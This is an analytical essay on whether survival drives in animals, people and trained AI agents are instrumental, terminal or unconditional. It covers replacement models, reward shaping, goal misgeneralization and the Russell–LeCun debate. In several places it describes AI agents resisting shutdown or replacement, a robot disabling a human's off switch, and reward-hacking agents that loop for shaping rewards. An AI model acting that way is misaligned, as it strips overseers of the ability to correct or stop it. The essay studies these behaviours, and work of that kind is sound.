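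### Substitutes that don't satisfy

An instrumental goal gives way to anything else that serves the same end equally well. Evolved drives often persist even then, because they respond to particular cues. For example, volunteers breathing extra carbon dioxide remain distressed even when they have a normal supply of oxygen.

The opposite error occurs when something satisfies a drive without serving the drive's purpose. A painkiller relieves a runner's sore knee while running continues to damage it, and an artificial sweetener provides a pleasant taste without supplying energy.

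The fear of drowning evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it does not depend on whether surviving would help a person reproduce. A man in a sinking boat would still be afraid if he had already decided not to have children. Nor would he calm down on learning that his brother planned to have several more, even though they would share some of his genes. The fear is also nearly independent of survival itself, since a swimmer with a reliable air supply can still panic underwater.

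### What drives yield to

During the Second World War, the American doctor Henry Beecher noticed that many badly wounded soldiers did not complain of pain. The men he described in *Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946) each had one of five kinds of severe wound, were mentally clear, and were not in shock. He questioned 215 of them, according to *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke, 2014), a history of medical ideas about pain. A third said they felt no pain, and another quarter said they felt only a little. Three quarters did not ask for pain relief, although the question reminded them that they could have it. Nearly half the men with penetrating abdominal wounds described their pain as bad, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds.

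Beecher thought that the strong emotions of combat might suppress pain, and that a wound also meant something different to a soldier. It got him out of danger and into a hospital, whereas a car accident was the start of a civilian's troubles. General numbness cannot be the whole explanation, because men who felt no pain from their wounds protested as loudly as anyone else when a needle was inserted clumsily.

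On Beecher's account, these soldiers felt less pain because the wound was good news, so they don't show that a greater good can outweigh pain, though people often cite them as proof of it. Bourke describes a better example, an experiment at McGill University in the late 1950s. Jewish women tolerated much more pain after researchers casually told them that Jews were worse than non-Jews at withstanding it. Protestant women did not react to a similar remark comparing them with non-Protestants in general, but they too endured more after hearing that Christians tolerated less pain than Jews. The women put up with pain they would otherwise have stopped, for the sake of their group's reputation.

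Other needs can also suppress pain. In 2018 Amber Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues reported that hunger reduced mice's responses to lasting, inflammatory pain but not to acute pain. A hungry mouse would stop tending an inflamed paw but still pull its foot away from something hot. *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found that thirst and signs of a predator also suppressed lasting pain, whatever the type of injury.

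The researchers traced the effect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. Some of its neurons become more active after an injury, and Penn Today reports that they keep firing while the pain lasts. Hunger, thirst or fear triggers the release of neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that quiets these neurons. This makes sense if lasting pain mostly serves to make an animal rest. A starving mouse needs to look for food instead of resting, but it still needs to avoid burning its foot.

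If human chronic pain resembles the lasting pain in these mice, it can therefore outlast its function and still be far from unconditional. The resemblance is uncertain because the mice had recent injuries.

The division between lasting and acute pain may also be less sharp in people. Wright, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, gave painful laser pulses to fourteen volunteers, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. The volunteers at first rated the pain lower when they were hungry, though the difference did not last. The study was small, but it is some evidence that hunger can reduce acute pain.

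Pain can also suppress feeding. Phua, Tan and colleagues activated a different set of pain-sensitive neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, and the mice ate less often and worked less hard for food (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, 2021).

### Feeding where a predator might be

Fear and hunger compete in a similar way. Suppose a small bird has a 20% chance of starving overnight if it stays hidden until dark. Going out to feed cuts that chance to 2% but carries a 5% risk of being killed by a hawk. The bird has an 80% chance of surviving until morning if it stays hidden and a 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, chance if it feeds. For a well-fed bird with only a 1% chance of starving, hiding is better, with a 99% chance of survival against at most 95% for going out. The bird therefore survives best if its fear yields to hunger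 when it is likely to starve but not when it is well fed.

Animals' brains can settle this conflict in either direction. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify brain pathway that prioritizes safety over other needs* describes a connection between the hypothalamus and the brainstem that sends threatened mice towards shelter even when food or company attracts them. *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety* (Pauli, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes parabrachial neurons that reduce feeding and increase anxiety when stimulated. Unpleasant stimuli activate these neurons, so they may stop mice from feeding in risky places. Some of the same brain areas respond to both hunger and fear, according to the review *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* (Comeras, Herzog and Tasan, 2019), so the two are not separate, competing systems.

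These trade-offs show that each drive is conditional, but hunger and fear both help to keep the animal alive, so a trade-off between them does not show that the animal puts anything ahead of survival. Stronger evidence comes from animals that risk their lives for something else. A parent that dies defending its young shows that evolved survival drives can yield, and selection can favour this if enough of its relatives survive as a result.

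### The drives that come closest

Breathing is probably the best candidate for an unconditional survival drive. People can hold their breath for a while, and trained divers for minutes, but the urge grows until they breathe or pass out. If they pass out, breathing normally restarts by itself. Blinking is similar, since nobody could put it off all afternoon, even for money.

A withdrawal reflex, which starts before the brain responds, is also close to unconditional, but cooks sometimes carry a hot dish to the table rather than drop it. People can override felt pain even more easily, as the women at McGill showed. Hunger can become very strong, yet ten prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death for a political cause in 1981.

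Drives like breathing are hard to override for a reward, partly because people have only limited deliberate control over the muscles involved. Someone offered a reward for not breathing will eventually breathe anyway, however large the reward. A drive can therefore be close to unconditional without its owner placing an enormous value on anything.

These stubborn drives are also narrow. The urge to breathe stops a person from holding their breath for five minutes, but it doesn't wake them when the room fills with carbon monoxide. The considered wish to stay alive covers every danger a person can understand, but people give it up for their children, friends or beliefs. Evolution seems to have produced a nearly unconditional urge to breathe, but no similar drive to survive in general.

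### An agent and its replacement

A simple example makes the difference between a terminal and an unconditional drive precise. An agent will finish a task with probability p, and someone offers to replace it with another agent that will finish it with probability q. A finished task is worth 1 and an unfinished one 0.

If the agent values only the task, continuing is worth p to it and being replaced is worth q. It accepts when

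q ≥ p.

Now suppose that it also gives a weight w to its own continuation. Continuing is then worth p + w, so it accepts only when

q − p ≥ w.

The agent's continuation is now a terminal goal, but not necessarily an unconditional one. The table shows the worst replacement that two such agents, one mediocre at the task and one very good, would each accept.

| Weight on continuing, w | Lowest q accepted if p = 0.5 | Lowest q accepted if p = 0.95 |
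|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | None |
| 1.2 | None | None |

Because q − p cannot exceed 1, an agent with w above 1 refuses every replacement. Its survival drive is unconditional for the same reason that a liking above 1 could override every belief in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. But the very good agent refuses a perfect replacement even when w is only 0.1, because the replacement would improve the task by at most 0.05. Refusing a perfect replacement shows only that w is greater than 1 − p. To find out whether a drive is unconditional, one would have to offer an excellent replacement to an agent that is bad at its job.

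Whether a survival drive is unconditional also depends on the stakes. If the finished task is worth V instead of 1, the agent accepts replacement when V(q − p) ≥ w. An agent with w = 1.2 would never step aside for a task worth 1, but for a task worth 10 it would step aside if the replacement were at least 12 percentage points more likely to finish it. Its drive is unconditional only if it never faces a task worth 1.2 or more.

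An agent can also refuse a better replacement when w is zero. It may not believe the replacement is better, in which case good evidence should change its mind. Or it may want to finish the task itself and place no value on what a successor achieves, as a person with wounded professional pride might. Such an agent ignores q, so it refuses any replacement as long as it has some chance of finishing.

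*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between two kinds of artificial agent. The first maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ·aₜ, where aₜ is 1 if the agent is still running at step t and 0 if not, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The second maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is its reward at step t, and keeps running only to collect reward. The paper assumes that the two can behave identically, so it proposes looking for differences inside the agent. Offering to replace each agent with a successor might reveal which kind it is, but only if the second agent's reward includes what its successor does. If the reward stops when the agent stops, both will refuse.

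The usual argument that AI systems would resist shutdown leaves out the possibility of a replacement. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". With no replacement, q is zero, and an agent that cares only about the coffee has a reason to keep running whenever p is above zero. If a second robot could fetch the coffee, that reason may disappear. Researchers have run replacement tests on language models. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to how researchers set up the scenario.

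The clearest test for a survival drive is whether an agent prefers to keep running after its task is done. Nothing is then left for it or a successor to achieve, so an agent that values only the task has no reason to continue. If running has no downside, an agent that puts any positive weight w on survival will prefer to continue. Because even a tiny w produces this preference, measuring the drive's size requires a different test, in which the agent must give up other gains to keep running.

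### Is the distinction confused?

All this assumes that goals are either instrumental or terminal, which some people doubt. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against the distinction with an analogy to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are only old genes on which many others now depend, and evolution could in principle replace them if it could do so without breaking the rest. Yet if we sorted genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake, chlorophyll genes would look terminal, because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve to fit around them. We could even make good predictions by treating them as terminal.

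Ngo thinks people start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them, which harden and give rise to further strategies. We can then describe which goals have power over which others, and how easily each could be replaced, without supposing that some have a special terminal quality. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek count survival among the values that were once instrumental to genetic fitness and have become terminal for humans, in *Terminal Value*, an encyclopaedia entry for AI researchers. But they also say it is not known whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

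The best reply is that instrumental and terminal goals respond differently to beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't. Someone who likes chocolate may keep eating it even if they believe it is bad for them. An instrumental goal can also rest on a mistake in a way that a liking cannot. Critics add that Ngo's account predicts that instrumental goals will harden into terminal ones more often than they do. Plenty of people do a job for the money for thirty years without coming to love it, and people fall in love with things the first time they try them.

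I think the reply succeeds for clear cases like spinach and chocolate, and Ngo is right about many of the others. A retired teacher may keep marking exam papers partly for the money, partly from habit and partly because she enjoys it. If the pay stopped, she might mark half as many. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether her goal is terminal, but we can say how much of it would survive the loss of its original purpose. All four tests can have answers that are matters of degree, and replaceability, which Ngo proposes to study instead, is close to what the substitute test measures.

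His objection is a bigger problem for the number w. The replacement example assumes that an agent gives its own continuation the same weight in every situation. If its goals are instead a collection of habits that particular situations trigger, it might readily accept replacement in one task and refuse it in another with the same p, q and stakes. No single w would then describe the agent, and a test in one setting would not reliably predict its behavior in another.

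## How learning can turn a means into an end

Natural selection takes many generations to make animals want food or fear snakes, but learning can turn a means into an end within a single lifetime. AI training is also a kind of learning, so it resembles this process more closely than it resembles natural selection. Psychologists and computer scientists have both studied hardening, the change after which a learner keeps pursuing a means even when it no longer serves its end.

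### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people want it for itself. They often want to have it more than they want to spend it, and their desire to have it can keep growing while they lose interest in what it could buy. Mill thought people associate money with the pleasures it brings until having it becomes a pleasure too. He was defending the claim that people desire only happiness, and he thought virtue could become part of someone's happiness in the same way.

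The American psychologist Gordon Allport named the change "functional autonomy" in 1937, arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. One of his examples was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a rich banker, but longs for the sea more than ever. Another was a workman who still feels he has to do his job well, although neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it.

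These examples don't prove that a means became an end. The sailor may have discovered at sea that he liked open air and good company, which he would have enjoyed however he came across them. The miser's savings still protect him against illness and unemployment. A better test would be to remove the original end under controlled conditions and see whether the behaviour continued.

### Rats that work for food they don't want

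Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson designed such a test for rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

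Pressing the lever must deliver no pellets in this last stage, because otherwise the rat could learn from their taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. If the rat presses less than it would for food it still likes, it must be combining two things it already knows: that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets no longer appeal to it. Moderately trained rats do press less, but after much longer training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

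Most psychologists call this a habit. They think repetition links the sight of the lever directly to pressing, so that the rat presses without thinking of pellets. If they are right, the rat keeps pressing after it no longer serves its original purpose, but pressing has not become something the rat wants. Allport's banker might buy a boat or move to the coast, whereas the rat's habit gives it no reason to look for another way of pressing levers. To show that the lever had become an end, an experimenter would have to find that the rat would learn something new to get to it.

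### The missing effect in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training had the same effect in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Afterward, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect and failed each time. One attempt followed Tricomi's design closely. Abstract images indicated which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn popcorn. After training, participants ate as much as they wanted of one snack, then saw the images again without rewards. The researchers compared how fast participants pressed the keys in this test with their speed at the end of training.

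| | One day of training | Three days of training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 27 |
| Training blocks of 20 seconds | 16 | 96 |
| Average key presses in training | 2,105 | 11,407 |
| Change for the snack they had not just eaten, in presses per second | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Change for the snack they had just eaten | −1.10 | −1.65 |

The rates at which people pressed for the two snacks differed by 1.41 presses per second after one day and 1.39 after three. More than five times as much practice made no measurable difference to how well people adjusted.

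Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and the other in a scanner, and neither found the effect. But when they sorted their participants into groups, most people in both training conditions seemed not to have adjusted at all. They concluded that one day of the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it on a full stomach and could save it for later.

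To test this, they used money, and changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss for 107 students. Long training again had no effect, and this time most participants behaved as people pursuing a goal would. Those who kept pressing for the loss were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier datasets, too, people were more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had reduced their desire for it less. This is good evidence that much of the apparent habit came from people still wanting the snack. Before concluding that a means has become an end, researchers have to check that people no longer want what it originally led to.

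*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports the same result from a different kind of test. The reward did not change, but pressing a key that had made it more likely now made it less likely. In three experiments, people with three days of training cut back their pressing as much as people with less training.

People do form habits, though, and the laboratory may be a poor place to create them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings, while most experiments allow only a short time for practice. People may also have habits that they override when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with extra practice at one set were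 biased towards it when they answered within about half a second to a second. By two and a half to three seconds the bias had mostly disappeared, so it was far from an unconditional drive.

### Stored values

Programs that learn by reinforcement show another way for a means to become attractive. A program could calculate a state's value, the total reward it can expect from there onward, afresh each time by working out everything the state might lead to. A quicker method is to store a number for each state and correct it after every visit. A common rule for this is

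V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward received in state s, s′ is the next state, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far one experience moves the stored number.

Suppose an office robot earns a reward of 10 for collecting coffee in the kitchen, which it reaches by a corridor that pays nothing. If γ is 0.9, the stored values settle at 10 for the kitchen and 9 for the corridor. The robot can now prefer the corridor to the stairwell without working out that there is coffee at the end of it. Then someone takes the coffee machine away. With α at 0.1, the stored values change like this:

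| Wasted trips | Stored value of the kitchen | Stored value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The corridor's value falls more slowly because the robot updates it from the kitchen's stored value, which is out of date. A robot that planned each trip would stop going as soon as it learned that the machine was gone. Outcome devaluation tests for this difference. An animal that relied on stored values would for a while keep pressing a lever that delivered nothing, much as the overtrained rats do.

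While its stored values are out of date, the robot behaves as if the corridor were worth visiting for its own sake. This wears off if the robot keeps learning. But if engineers stop the learning before they put the robot to use, the corridor will keep its value of 9 indefinitely. The value will also last if the corridor itself gives a reward, because every visit then confirms it. Natural selection did something similar when it made thirst unpleasant, and designers of AI systems sometimes do it on purpose.

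### Rewarding progress safely

If a program gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal, it may take a very long time to learn anything. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes two cases in which this went wrong. One program, which had to steer a bicycle to a goal, was rewarded for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting rewards indefinitely without arriving. Another program, in a boat race, drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the lap.

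Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to prevent this in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. Whenever the program moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The program thus gains reward by moving to a better state and loses reward when it leaves one. When the bonuses are added up over an endless run, with later ones discounted as usual, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because every other potential appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. The program can't change −Φ(s₀), so the bonus changes the total for every course of action by the same amount, and whichever was best before is still best.

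For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the start and 10 at a halfway point. Reaching the halfway point adds 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9, to the reward. Each further step spent there subtracts 1, and over an endless stay those penalties add up to 9 after discounting. Going straight back to the start subtracts 10 one step later, which is also 9 after discounting. The program receives an early reward for reaching the halfway point, but gains nothing overall from staying there or going back and forth.

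Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus for moving between states will change the best behavior in some environment. The bicycle's bonus did so because the program gained it by approaching the goal and lost nothing by riding away.

### When a designer mistakes value for reward

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask how much harm a designer does by slightly rewarding a means to an end. They focus on a designer's error about human goals and discuss survival only briefly. They imagine an AI assistant that sees a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them because she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

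Let r be the reward that expresses what people really want, and let V* be the value of each state to an agent that acts in the best possible way. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward that mixes the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*.

The number β measures how far the designer has confused value with reward. The proxy is correct when β is 0 and counts every promising state as a success when β is 1.

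The paper's example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or go straight to the terminal goal. After the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

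If ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst possible result is −1 per step, which an agent earns by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

Only differences in V* matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. An agent at the instrumental goal avoids an average wait of 15 steps, each worth 1.12, so that state has a value of 16.76. The terminal goal gives a reward of 20 and takes one step, so its value is 20 − 1.12, or 18.88. The proxy at the instrumental goal is therefore −(1 − β) + 16.76β, which rises quickly with β.

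| β | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward per step for always moving on | True reward per step of the option with the higher proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1 |

The designer's mistake does no harm until β reaches about 0.126, beyond which the agent does as badly as possible. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, that threshold drops to about 0.002. By the paper's first theorem, any confusion, however small, will leave the agent stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. A large M alone is not sufficient, since with ε at 1/15 the threshold never falls below about 0.07.

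This happens because the agent can reach the terminal goal only rarely but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem. If V* is the potential and we ignore discounting, the agent gets no bonus for staying where it is. It gains 16.76 for reaching the instrumental goal and another 2.12 for reaching the terminal goal, then loses 18.88 when it returns to the common state.

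The other two theorems concern programs that learn a reward from people's choices. In a common method, a person picks the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program assumes that the chosen clip contained more reward. But people also care about where a clip ends. Suppose both clips begin in the common state and only one ends at the instrumental goal. Someone who knows the way will choose that one, although that state carries a penalty of 1, and the program will infer that being there is good in itself.

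The second theorem shows that with enough one-step comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). By the third theorem, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 for ε = 1/15. The trip is worth making only if M is more than 1, so the agent gets stuck in nearly every case where the trip is worthwhile. With longer clips, the program would see more of the real reward and learn a mixture of that reward and V* instead.

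Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The result that the learned reward equals V* plus a constant holds for any environment with a finite number of states, but the proof that agents get stuck covers only the three-state example. The two theorems about people's choices assume that people judge the value of each state perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also think their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. They discuss shutdown in one short passage. If the human's goal is for an agent to shut down, a confused proxy would reward steps towards shutting down, and the agent might stay on to keep taking them. They call this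 self-preservation as an end in itself, but the agent stays on only to collect more reward, so its continued running is still a means.

### Agents that collect useless keys

A trained agent can pursue a means too far even when the designer's reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning agents. In one task, an agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but collecting a key earns nothing.

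During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation". An agent performs competently in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. They suggest collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because the agent came across keys more often on the way to a reward.

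The agent's behaviour passes one test of a terminal goal, since it persisted after it had stopped serving its function, but this doesn't show that the agent wanted keys for their own sake. An agent that wanted only chests would have acted the same way if it had learned from training that keys are always worth having. A person with that mistaken belief would stop once somebody explained the mistake, but nobody could explain it to this agent.

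The agent may also have had no goal and only learned a set of responses, like a rat with a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by testing whether a fixed policy or the pursuit of some reward better explains the agent's path. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For a program that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. They did not apply the method to the keys and chests.

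The researchers did examine both parts of an agent trained on another game, in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. One part of the network chooses actions and the other estimates values. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They then made the wall passable. The part that estimates values gave its highest score to positions just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value estimates fitted one substitute for the coin and the actions fitted another, so it would be hard to say which was the agent's real goal.

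Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training may not correct this sort of mistake. If the means and the end call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always pursues the means can lose at most 1% of the best possible score. Training rarely finds the exact best behaviour, so it may well leave the agent that way. Natural selection has the same difficulty correcting hedgehogs' habit of rolling up in front of cars, as long as most of the dangers they meet are foxes.

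In the researchers' new version of the keys-and-chests task, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents given standard training collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of their training levels were like the test levels. In a similar task with a mouse, some cheese and a dish, 1% was enough.

They also tried a method that keeps searching for levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that collects useless keys does badly on levels with few chests, so the method should select more of those levels. This helped in most cases. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score, and in the keys-and-chests task, one version that estimated it from the agent's own past results did worse than standard training. If an agent has seldom opened all the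 chests in a level, its past results give little evidence that a higher score is possible.

### Goals that outlast a second round of training

In all these experiments the reward stayed the same and the surroundings changed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward itself. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents further, with a new object as the goal, to produce another 96. They placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

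The agents' choices were fairly consistent: a single score for each object predicted about 90% of the clear preferences that the researchers had left out when calculating the scores. The first round of training also had lasting effects. After training on a blue object and then on a red cross, one agent still strongly favoured blue objects and objects shaped like the first one. The same pattern appeared across the agents with two rounds of training.

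When the two goals shared a colour or a shape, the agents came to value the shared feature more, and learned to value the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which training raises the value of the current goal's features until their total is high enough to make the agent pursue that goal. Suppose the total has to reach 1 and agents notice all features equally.

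| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the second round begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds only the remaining 0.5, which it divides between red and cross. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds, so the agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, even though it was just trained to find a cross.

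The full model also allows for some features standing out more than others, and it predicted the agents' preferences better than a version that used only the last goal. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well as the full model. So early training clearly mattered in these experiments, but its place in the order mattered much less than the fact that it happened. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one type of maze, so the details may not hold elsewhere.

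Each group of experiments captures only part of what Allport described. The keys were a means to opening chests, but the agent never had a chance to learn that they had stopped being useful. The blue object was an end from the start, never a means to reaching the red cross. Those 96 agents also lost nothing by keeping an old preference, because the mazes in their second round contained only the new goal. Allport's banker, by contrast, gives up something whenever he leaves his desk for the sea. In Brown and Young's model, adding a second object that earns no reward causes training to lower the value of that object's features. The model therefore predicts that the agents' attachment to the old goal would have weakened if it had appeared in the second round without earning reward.

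## The argument from evolved drives to trained AI systems

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule will need power and protection for centuries. The sleeper could leave it in one well-supplied place, like a rooted plant, but the place might not stay safe. A better plan is to build a robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and moves out of danger. It will meet other robots, some of which look after other sleepers and need the same energy. The sleeper can't foresee all this and won't be awake to give orders, so the robot must be able to make its own plans.

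Dennett compared the sleeper to our genes and the robot to us. For the sleeper, the robot's survival is only a means to their own. But while the robot carries the capsule, nearly everything that protects the robot also protects the sleeper, so a robot that simply avoided damage to itself would protect the sleeper almost as well as one that aimed to. The two robots would behave differently if the sleeper died, when the first would keep looking for energy, or if the robot could save the capsule only by pushing it clear of a landslide and staying behind.

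Training might produce an AI system like the robot that simply avoids damage. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Continued operation helps an agent to achieve most goals.
2. Training rewards behaviour that depends on continued operation.
3. Training, like natural selection, can install a cheap stand-in, such as a liking for staying on, instead of the reasoning that shows when staying on is useful.
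4. The stand-in persists when staying on stops being useful.

If all four premises are true, training could give an AI system survival as a terminal goal, though not necessarily a strong one. The first premise alone supports a better-known worry, that an AI system would resist shutdown only because it had a task to finish.

### Staying on to finish the job

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. Omohundro assumed only that the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, regardless of how engineers built it.

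Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reached a similar conclusion with more qualifications. People seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake, but designers could build an artificial agent without this value. The agent would still often have a reason to keep existing if its goal lay some way in the future and it could help achieve it. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading here because it suggests an urge that people sometimes resist through willpower. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to do so.

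An agent can therefore pursue survival as a means to a goal without having a survival drive. If it can plan, it will work out that it has to stay on to achieve its goal, and it will stop trying to stay on when that reason disappears. Training only has to produce the goal and the ability to plan.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador overlooked this in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence and the survival instinct go together in animals only because natural selection produced both. In their view, AI systems, which did not go through natural selection, never needed to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. This is a reasonable argument against expecting an AI system to have a gazelle's fear of cheetahs, but it does not apply to the chess robot, which has no such instinct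 either.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online exchange in which Stuart Russell described a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it does so, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best solution includes pressing the button.

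Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous for a robot, because they retaliate. LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid not to include safeguards in the robot's objective. A little arithmetic shows how much these replies achieve. Let the coffee be worth V, let e be the probability that the human switches the robot off, and let d be the probability that pressing the button goes wrong and costs the robot the coffee anyway. Designers can also add a penalty, L, for pressing it. Leaving the human alone is then worth V(1 − e), and pressing the button is worth V(1 − d) − L, so the robot presses it when

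V(e − d) > L.

Russell's version sets d and L to zero, so any risk of shutdown is enough to make the robot disable the button. If d is larger than e, as Zador expected, the robot leaves the button alone even without a penalty. LeCun's safeguard also works if the coffee is worth 1 and L is at least 1, because e − d cannot exceed 1. But if the task is worth 1,000, the risk of shutdown is 1% and the button always works, the left side is 10. A penalty of 1 no longer stops the robot, because the penalty needed grows with the task's value.

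It also has to cover the right actions. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of harming anyone. Russell replied that designers want to avoid the forcefield too. LeCun expected people to correct such oversights as they came up, much as legislators amend laws, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this showed that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Facebook's engineers could at least change the objective, because the software didn't prevent them from doing so.

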